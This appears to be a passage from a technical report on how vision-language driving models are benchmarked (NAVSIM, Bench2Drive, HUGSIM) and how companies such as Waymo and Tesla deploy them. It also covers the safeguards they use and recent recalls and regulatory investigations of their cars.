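In closed loop, the car keeps both its offset and its new heading. A 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre-wide lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It crosses the line after 41 metres, or 4.1 seconds.

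A model that has learned to steer back can limit the drift. If it corrects the curvature by 0.002 per metre for every metre the car is off centre, the correction cancels the bias once the car is half a metre off. But recordings of human drivers contain few such corrections to imitate.

Errors in speed can grow too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes a car that drives slightly too slowly. It loses about 2% of its progress over four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. The paper proposes this as a likely mechanism but doesn't measure it.

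### NAVSIM: scoring a four-second plan

In NAVSIM, a model receives real sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. Software then moves a simulated car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new images and can't revise its plan. The score for each scene, called PDMS, is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

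- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading at any point on its path, and otherwise 1.
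- C (comfort) depends on whether the acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

The benchmark score is the average of the scene scores, usually given out of 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against averaging each part across scenes first and then applying the formula. For DriveSTA-Scale, that would give 94.6 rather than 95.6.

Suppose a car brakes gently for a ball and covers 60% of the reference distance. It scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 83 out of 100. A car that drives on at full speed scores 100 if nobody followed the ball in the recording. NAVSIM can't reward the first car for slowing down in case a child ran out, though it can penalise a collision if a child does appear.

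NAVSIM also addressed the flaws of nuScenes. It took the direction command from the lane map instead of the human driver's path. It also removed scenes where keeping the same speed and heading scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. This filtering lowered the average score for keeping the same speed and heading from 79 to about 21, and raised the human average from 91 to about 95. A network given only the ego state and the direction command scored 65.6, while planners with cameras scored about 84, so cameras matter more in this test than in nuScenes.

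The best planners now score slightly higher than the human drivers' 94.8, but this doesn't make them safer. DriveSTA-Scale scores 93.4 for progress, compared with 87.5 for the human drivers. It loses 0.7 points for at-fault collisions. If each collision involved a road user, that would mean collisions in about 85 of the 12,146 test plans, or about one for every ten minutes of planned driving, though the scenes were chosen to be difficult and the other traffic can't react. The human drivers had no at-fault collisions, partly because of the filtering.

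#### The second version

The first version ignores traffic lights. NAVSIM v2 adds them, along with driving direction (DDC), lane keeping (LK) and a check that successive plans fit together comfortably (EC). *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula, where TL stands for traffic light compliance:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TL} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

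Its hardest set of scenes, navhard, also tests the planner from simulated positions that a car might have reached four seconds later. The benchmark multiplies the score for the real scene by the average score for these follow-ups, so a planner with 80 on the first and 65 on the second gets about 52. This is partly why the best camera-based planner in Rao and colleagues' comparison scores only 57.1 on navhard, and that score doesn't mean that the car fails almost half the time.

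Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Jain and colleagues note that a September 2025 correction to the scoring software raised v2 scores by 2 to 7 points, more than the gap between many planners.

### Bench2Drive: driving a whole route

Bench2Drive tests closed-loop driving among reacting traffic on 220 routes in CARLA. Each route has one dangerous situation, drawn from 44 types. With $\text{RC}_i$ as the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and $p_{ij}$ as the penalty factor for its $j$-th offence, the driving score over $n$ routes is

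$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{RC}_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}$$

In *SafeDrive* (2026), the factors are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting anything else, and 0.70 for running a red light or taking too long. A car that hits one pedestrian but completes the route therefore still scores 50 out of 100. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes with a driving score of 100, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024).

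The standard rules leave slow driving out of the driving score and report it separately as efficiency, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under these rules but 65.9 under CARLA's own rules, which penalise slowness.

Closed-loop tests can also reward a driving policy that ignores the road. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compares simple policies in a highway simulator. The best one used no images and always gave the same command. It travelled 15.7% farther than a scripted controller and crashed a twelfth as often. Three of the VLMs in the study settled on slowing down and scored well for the same reason. The scripted controller was weak, crashing in 37.5% of its runs, but the result shows why closed-loop scores should be compared with the score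 of a policy that uses no images.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long and that models have often trained in the same simulated towns. The 220 routes total about 33 kilometres. The score can also vary by around five points between runs of the same model.

### Simulators rebuilt from real footage

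CARLA's images are computer graphics, and a model may behave differently with real ones. Another kind of simulator reconstructs a street from recorded footage and generates what the cameras would see from the car's new position. NeuroNCAP and NVIDIA's AlpaSim work this way. Their results can contradict the path error. For example, heavy pruning raised Alpamayo 1.5's path error but also raised its AlpaSim score.

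The 56% at the start of this section comes from HUGSIM, which *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes as a photorealistic closed-loop test built from real driving scenes. On average, DriveSTA-Scale completed 84.5% of each route at the easy level and about 40% at the two hardest levels. Its overall HUGSIM score, which also covers collisions, staying on the road and comfort, was 46.7 out of 100, the best average in Rao and colleagues' comparison.

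The images these simulators generate tend to get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, but testing whether it can recover from a mistake requires accurate images there. Guan and colleagues say that developers have to validate both the images and the behaviour of the simulated traffic.

### Does a good NAVSIM score carry over?

NAVSIM compared its score with closed-loop driving results for 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator. For every type of planner, the score tracked closed-loop results better than distance-based scores did. The planners received exact maps and the positions of other road users, so the experiment didn't cover errors in reading camera images.

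*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* uses published results to compare the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores of eight camera-based planners. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90. NAVSIM's progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with Bench2Drive, while its collision score had only 0.45. The lower figure doesn't mean collisions matter less, because all eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

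Only three pairs of planners ranked in a different order on the two tests, and two of those pairs include SafeDrive. It scored 91.6 on NAVSIM but 66.8 on Bench2Drive, while Hydra-NeXt scored 88.6 and 73.9. The comparison attributes the reversal to SafeDrive's caution, but different scoring rules could also explain it. SafeDrive's penalties include one for driving too slowly, and Hydra-NeXt's 73.9 was calculated without it. With that penalty, Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9, slightly below SafeDrive. So the two tests may agree even more closely than the correlation suggests.

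This agreement covers planners that scored from 83 to 94 on NAVSIM. The top planners' scores are now much closer together, and small differences on NAVSIM can accompany large ones in closed-loop tests. Adding a step that refines its paths raised the score of Rao and colleagues' planner from 94.8 to 95.1 on NAVSIM and from 36.9 to 44.0 on HUGSIM. Similarly, in *DriveMind* (2026), a component that tracks the planner's estimate of the scene over time added 2.8 points on NAVSIM and much more on Bench2Drive, where an early misreading affects everything that follows.

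Small leads on NAVSIM may also be due to chance. NAVSIM's developers trained the same network three times and got scores of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. *CARE-Drive* (2026) reports a lead of 0.8 points over AutoVLA, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.7. Rao and colleagues trained each version of their planner once and reported the checkpoint that did best on the test itself, which tends to inflate scores slightly.

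NAVSIM is therefore useful for sorting good planners from poor ones, but it can't settle which of two leading planners drives better.

### Which planners score highest?

These are leading NAVSIM scores as of November 2026, mostly from Rao and colleagues' comparison. RefineDrive's score comes from *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | Language model | Training scenes | NAVSIM v1 score |
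|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSTA-Scale | No | 233,000 | 95.6 |
| DriveZero-Scale | No | 337,000 | 95.3 |
| DriveSTA | No | 103,000 | 95.1 |
| ChainFlow-VLA | Yes | 103,000 | 94.8 |
| RefineDrive | Yes | 103,000 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 185,000 | 89.1 |

Trained on the same 103,000 scenes, the best planner with a language model scores only 0.3 points below DriveSTA, but it takes 1.3 seconds per plan, compared with DriveSTA's 0.35 on the same hardware. The scene counts don't include what the models learned from before driving training, and the models differ in size.

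*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiled Bench2Drive results in June 2026. The last two columns come from Fail2Drive, a related test that compares standard scenarios with rare ones such as animals crossing or a fully blocked road.

| Planner | Language model | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, standard | Success, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | No | 96.3 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
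| TFv6 | No | 95.0 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| BLUE | Yes | 90.6 | 84.0% | 59.0% |
| BevAD | No | 88.1 | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Rule-based driver with exact information | No | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

BridgeDrive and TFv6 also use lidar, so comparing them with BLUE, which has a single camera, isn't fair. BevAD uses only cameras, though it has six. It did about as well as BLUE in standard scenarios and scored ten points higher in rare ones, where general knowledge from a language model should help most.

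Training data can matter more than model design. *Commit2Drive* (2026) scores 78.5 on Bench2Drive with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, while SimLingo, at a similar size, reaches 85.1 after training on its own dataset. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports that a planner without language doubled the success rate of its nearest rival in 2024, and attributes this partly to a better expert driver in the training data.

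#### Turning the language on and off

Ling and colleagues made the fairest comparison by driving the same model, SimLingo, along Bench2Drive's routes many times with and without its written reasoning. The reasoning clearly helped on 14.5% of the routes, hurt on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest. The model succeeded on 66.9% of routes with written reasoning at nearly every step and 69.6% without any, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

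They then trained a small network, BLUE, to decide from SimLingo's internal state when SimLingo should write text. BLUE turned the text on about 21% of the time and raised the success rate to 76.2%. Turning the text on at random about as often gave 70.0%, so the choice of moments mattered. Using text only on complex routes gave 71.4% at best, which counts somewhat against the idea that a car should reason in words when the road gets difficult. The right moments also depended on the model, since a network trained for another VLA, CriticVLA, raised SimLingo's success rate only to 71.6%.

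On NAVSIM, another model, ReCogDrive, scored 84.1 with language and 86.0 without. This comparison isolates the effect of language less well, because the language version also wrote its path as text, while the other used a separate planner.

NVIDIA's comparison for *Alpamayo-R1* was more favourable to written reasoning, but Jain and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding facts from a VLM to a strong planner. When the data and model are kept the same, language can evidently help a planner in some situations, but it doesn't reliably improve the average score.

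### Training on diagnosed failures

RefineDrive, from September 2026, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's NAVSIM score from 87.7 to 91.7. Sun and colleagues first had the model plan paths for the training scenes and used the simulator to find the paths that hit something or left the road. For each failure, software used the simulator's data to write a short diagnosis, such as which object the car would hit and when, or on which side it left the road.

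The software then searched a bank of human paths for one that was safe in that scene and close to the failed path, so that the correction would be small. For example, if a planned path passes too close to a parked van but is otherwise good, the model learns to leave more room. Learning from the path the human driver took in that scene might instead have taught it to wait behind the van.

In training, the model was given the failed path and had to write the diagnosis and the corrected path. This raised the score to 88.6, compared with 88.3 without the diagnosis and 88.2 with the human driver's path as the correction. Reinforcement learning produced the rest of the gain. Its reward gave any safe path between 2 and 2.75 points and any unsafe one at most 1, so faster progress could never make an unsafe path score higher than a safe one. On the road, the model would plan without writing a diagnosis.

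Reinforcement learning without the practice on failures scored 91.2, so the practice added only half a point to the final score. That overall score largely hides that the practice improved safety but reduced progress. The collision score rose from 97.8 to 98.7, so the model lost about 40% fewer points to at-fault collisions, while the progress score fell from 88.8 to 87.2.

Sun and colleagues used the same simulator rules to find failures, choose corrections, set rewards and measure the result. They don't report a closed-loop test, so it isn't known whether the model also recovers better from its own errors.

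### How many miles would be enough?

Driving on real roads removes the doubts about simulated images and traffic, but serious failures are rare. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car causes a certain kind of crash less than once in 100 million miles, roughly the rate of fatal crashes on American roads. If such crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is

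$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

For 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% for a car that only just misses the target:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = 3.0 \times 100 \text{ million} \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need three years without such a crash. If one happened, the requirement would rise to about 474 million miles. The cars also have to be driven on roads and in weather similar to those where they will be used, and the old miles may no longer count after a major software update.

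By the same calculation, a planner that passed all 12,146 NAVSIM scenes could still fail in one of every 4,050 similar scenes, or once in four and a half hours of such driving. A planner that completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes could still fail on 1.4% of similar routes.

Benchmarks concentrate on difficult moments, so a developer can learn more from a benchmark mile than from an ordinary mile on the road. But to turn a benchmark result into a crash rate, the developer would have to know how often each kind of difficult moment occurs in real traffic. A simulator could run 300 million miles quickly, but those miles would put an upper limit on the crash rate only in the simulated world, which may lack situations that cause real crashes.

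## How is it used on public roads, and what guards against its errors?

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. They use a VLM, but only as an advisory input to the software that does the driving. VLAs that plan the whole path have so far driven mostly with a person at the wheel who can take over. Companies want to build large driverless fleets around such models, but none exist yet.

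### Who uses these models, and for what?

The table lists the main uses as the companies describe them. Their statements are good evidence of what they have built or ordered, but not of how well those systems work.

| Company | What the model does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advises the driving software; related models train and judge it | Driverless taxis in American cities |
| NVIDIA | Drives (Alpamayo 2 Edge); writes training labels (Alpamayo 2 Super) | Software for carmakers and taxi companies |
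| Bolt | Drives, using NVIDIA's software | Planned |
| Wayve | Drives and comments on its driving, in research | Road tests |
| Li Auto | Advised a faster network from 2024; began to drive in 2025 | Customers' cars, with a human driver |
| XPeng | Drives | Customers' cars, with a human driver |

Waymo's latest recalls apparently cover its whole fleet, which has 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

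Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, wants a fleet more than five times that size. In October 2026, it chose NVIDIA's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis made by Lucid, according to Lambert's *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (2026). Bolt intends to start by collecting driving data in Madrid in 2027, if regulators approve, and then to concentrate on Germany. Volvo Cars will also use Alpamayo, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report on NVIDIA's Berlin conference. Mercedes-Benz expects German approval soon for a city driving assistant that it developed with NVIDIA. These plans are not yet evidence of how Alpamayo drives a taxi without a human driver.

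In 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto paired a slow VLM with a fast driving network, an approach based on DriveVLM, which it had helped develop. A year later, it began moving its customers' cars to a VLA that does the driving. XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, announced a VLA in November 2025 that goes from images to actions without writing out words in between. Skipping that step should save time, but it presumably leaves engineers less to read after a mistake. Wayve, a British company, tested a VLA called LINGO-2 on public roads in 2024. It's unclear how much the software Wayve now offers carmakers depends on language.

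### Waymo's layers

Waymo wants help from its VLM in scenes that its driving data rarely covers. Its main example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision. The VLM, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets the gesture in its context and passes a "hint" to the driving software. Other parts of the system supply what a slow model with a poor sense of distance can't:

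- Lidar measures the shape and position of objects, and radar measures their speed. Radar also works in heavy rain, fog and dust, where cameras struggle.
- A detailed map tells the car about the road in advance. Waymo treats the map as one more input, a kind of memory, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.
- A separate AI-based layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.
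- When the Critic flags poor driving among the millions of miles that the fleet covers each week, Waymo generates a better response to the same situation, trains on it and tests the new software in simulation before release.

Waymo's checking layer may be only partly separate from the network that generates the trajectories, although the company calls it independent. In Waymo's earlier description of the design, that network also produces signals for validating the trajectories. If it misunderstands the scene, some of the information the checker receives may be wrong in the same way.

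### One misread hand signal

Suppose an officer at a junction holds up a palm to stop the car, and the VLM misreads the gesture as a wave to go ahead. The driving software accepts the hint and plans a path across the junction. Whether another layer catches the mistake depends on what else is there:

| Safeguard | A car is crossing | Clear junction, red light | Clear junction, green light |
|---|---|---|---|
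| Lidar and radar | Detect the crossing car | Find no obstacle | Find no obstacle |
| Map and traffic light | Little help | Indicate that the car must stop | Agree with the wrong hint |
| Trajectory check | Should reject the path | Should reject the path | Would probably accept it |

Misreading an officer's signal to stop is most dangerous when the junction is clear and the light is green. The officer may be holding traffic for an ambulance still hidden behind a building. The planned path stays within the car's physical limits and hits nothing the sensors can detect, so the only evidence against it is the gesture that the VLM misread.

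Police officers sometimes wave drivers through a red light, and a checker that always enforced the light would then block a correct hint to proceed. If the checker lets an officer's signal override the light, a misread signal can also send the car through it. Waymo hasn't explained publicly how its software handles such conflicts.

Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff, but only if the software detects that it needs help. The tests with glare suggest that a model's confidence can stay the same even when it makes more mistakes. The Critic might flag the error after the drive, but that could only help on later drives.

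#### Why two layers can fail together

Multiplying the error rates of the layers gives the combined error rate only if their failures are unrelated. In that case, if the VLM dangerously misreads one hand signal in 1,000 and the checker misses one bad path in 100, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 signals.

Now suppose that a tenth of the misreadings have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as a lorry hiding both the officer and the crossing traffic. The rate becomes

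$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{100}\right) = 0.000109$$

That is about one signal in 9,200, or eleven times as many failures. These invented numbers illustrate why the checker should have its own sources of information. A more accurate checker would barely help here, since even if it never failed in the other cases, the failure rate would still be one in 10,000 signals.

#### What happens after a rejection?

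When a checker rejects a path, the car needs a safer one, and the usual fallback is to slow down and stop. Stopping gently from 105 km/h takes about 140 metres once the brakes act.

Where the car stops also matters. When an officer's hand signal is unclear, the car can reasonably wait in front of the officer, but a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it, and one that stops on a railway crossing or in rising water may be worse off than if it had kept going. So the fallback also requires some understanding of the scene, which a VLM that has misread the scene can't be relied on to provide.

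Companies can also keep cars away from situations they handle badly, as Waymo has done with freeways and flooded roads. This safeguard is crude, but it doesn't require the car to detect anything.

### Are cameras and one large network enough?

Tesla is betting that a car can drive itself with cameras as its only sensors and one large network that turns their images into driving commands. Wayve and Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, also favour a single end-to-end network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). This choice doesn't commit them to using only cameras.

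One argument for relying on cameras is that people drive mainly by sight. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which can record many more rare events than a small fleet with expensive sensors. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which one to use when they disagree.

The case for a single network rests largely on the information lost between separate modules. Waymo accepts much of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models, such as those for pedestrians and traffic lights, with a few large ones, because the specialised models became too hard to maintain. Understanding AI finds Waymo's design similar to the way Tesla and Wayve describe theirs. But Waymo still rejects sending a network's output straight to the steering without a separate check.

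Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. He said that pure end-to-end systems hadn't met Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates at, and that Waymo had found visibility far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, the standards it wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing behind it.

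Waymo also doubts that developers can reach driverless operation by gradually improving a driver assistance system. It calls this approach a "false summit", and Electrek, in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets the remark as aimed at Tesla. Waymo argues that a supervising human may handle unusual situations without anyone noticing that the software would have failed. This is a fair objection to counting supervised miles as driverless miles, but it has no bearing on whether cameras alone are enough.

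NVIDIA takes an intermediate position. It has described a system for Mercedes-Benz that runs conventional safety software alongside an end-to-end network. In Berlin, it also presented Halos SAFE, a framework that connects simulation, hardware tests, road tests and fleet monitoring so that developers can trace the evidence for each safety claim, though the quality of that evidence still depends on the tests.

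Extra sensors help when a camera can't detect something, but they help much less when the car detects everything and misinterprets it, as in several of Waymo's recent failures.

### What has gone wrong on the road?

Most of the public evidence comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects and receives recall filings. A recall of a self-driving car is often a software update that the company has already installed. The companies and regulators have not disclosed whether a VLM contributed to any of the following cases.

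#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. The software then sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. The cars had recognised the bus, so better cameras or lidar wouldn't have helped. The VLM's output feeds into these predictions and could have contributed to the error, but the filing gives no evidence that it did.

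Passing a stopped school bus also breaks traffic law, and Waymo's trajectory check is supposed to catch such violations. Waymo hasn't explained why it didn't.

The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It finished updating the 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and that there were six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

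In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is still open and isn't a finding of fault. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

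#### Flooded roads

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. As with the school buses, it made the wrong choice even though it had detected the danger.

A VLM's general knowledge ought to help in this scene, because text from the web contains many warnings about driving into floodwater. It isn't known whether Waymo's VLM produced such a warning that the driving software overrode, or produced none.

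Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it used weather data and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that might flood. In May it was still developing a permanent fix, and there appears to be no public record of one since.

#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems at roadworks have lasted longer. In April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

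Waymo's update made the cars better at recognising roadworks, slowed them down when they might be in roadworks, and let remote staff help more. All the cars had it by 29 June. Rivers reports that Waymo counted 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without collisions or injuries.

Another car met a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, and tried to overtake them on the hard shoulder. Even drivers who have never seen a rolling road block will usually stay behind the police, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. Working out what the police want from an unfamiliar manoeuvre is close to what Waymo says its VLM is for.

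California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy.

#### Police signals and dark traffic lights

The second November recall resembles the example of the misread hand signal. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

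So the car seems to have recognized the signal and then lost it. If that is right, a VLM that reads gestures better wouldn't solve the problem. The software would have to keep the instruction in memory until somebody cancels it, even if a bus hides the officer for ten seconds. The other layers also didn't prevent the crash. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

Hogan lists harder cases, such as someone other than a police officer waving the car through a red light. A VLM might recognise a uniform, but road workers and bystanders also direct traffic, and it isn't obvious whom a car should obey.

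During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped at or near dark traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a rush of requests caused delays. Remote help works well when cars need it one at a time, but a power cut, flood or snowstorm can leave hundreds needing it at once.

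#### Sun glare, fog and dust

The main investigation into crashes in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust degraded the cameras' view. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage.

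Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two models. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". NHTSA thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras. Tesla had until 12 August to respond. The investigation has reached the last stage before NHTSA either closes it or seeks a recall, and no outcome appears to be public.

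These crashes fit Waymo's argument that software can't interpret what its sensors can't detect. But nine crashes don't show how often the system fails in glare without knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. They also don't show that radar would have prevented them, since a driver was supposed to be watching in every case.

The driver is the main safeguard in a supervised car, but low sun can dazzle both the driver and the cameras at once. The car therefore has to detect when its view is poor and warn the driver clearly. NHTSA is also looking at a 2024 change in which Tesla switched its degraded-performance alert from red to yellow and removed the sound.

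In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes while using the same system. It initially covered about 2.88 million cars, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

### Why doesn't a crash rate measure the VLM?

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, and it has since put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. These figures measure the whole service, including the lidar, the maps, the trajectory check, the remote staff and the choice of roads. They provide very little evidence about the VLM, which matters in only a small share of the miles.

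Suppose a VLM's hint affects the car's path once in 10,000 miles and is dangerously wrong in a tenth of those cases, and the other layers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes that would follow. The VLM then causes one crash in 10 million miles, or 20 in 200 million. If the fleet has 200 crashes of all kinds over that distance, and the VLM becomes twice as likely to be wrong, the total rises to about 220. Chance alone makes a count of 200 vary by about 14 in either direction, and often by more, so nobody could detect the change from the total.

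Many of the failures described above aren't counted in the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour in its school bus recall or from the closed lanes in its November recall. A crash rate can also improve because a company avoids difficult roads. Waymo's cars are off the freeways, so its next figures will cover a different mix of driving, whether or not the software has improved.

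A more direct test would replay the same moments in a simulator with and without the VLM's hints, and count how often a hint changed the path and how often the change improved it. Ling and colleagues made a similar comparison for SimLingo's written reasoning. Waymo has the recordings and the simulator to do this for its own VLM but doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.
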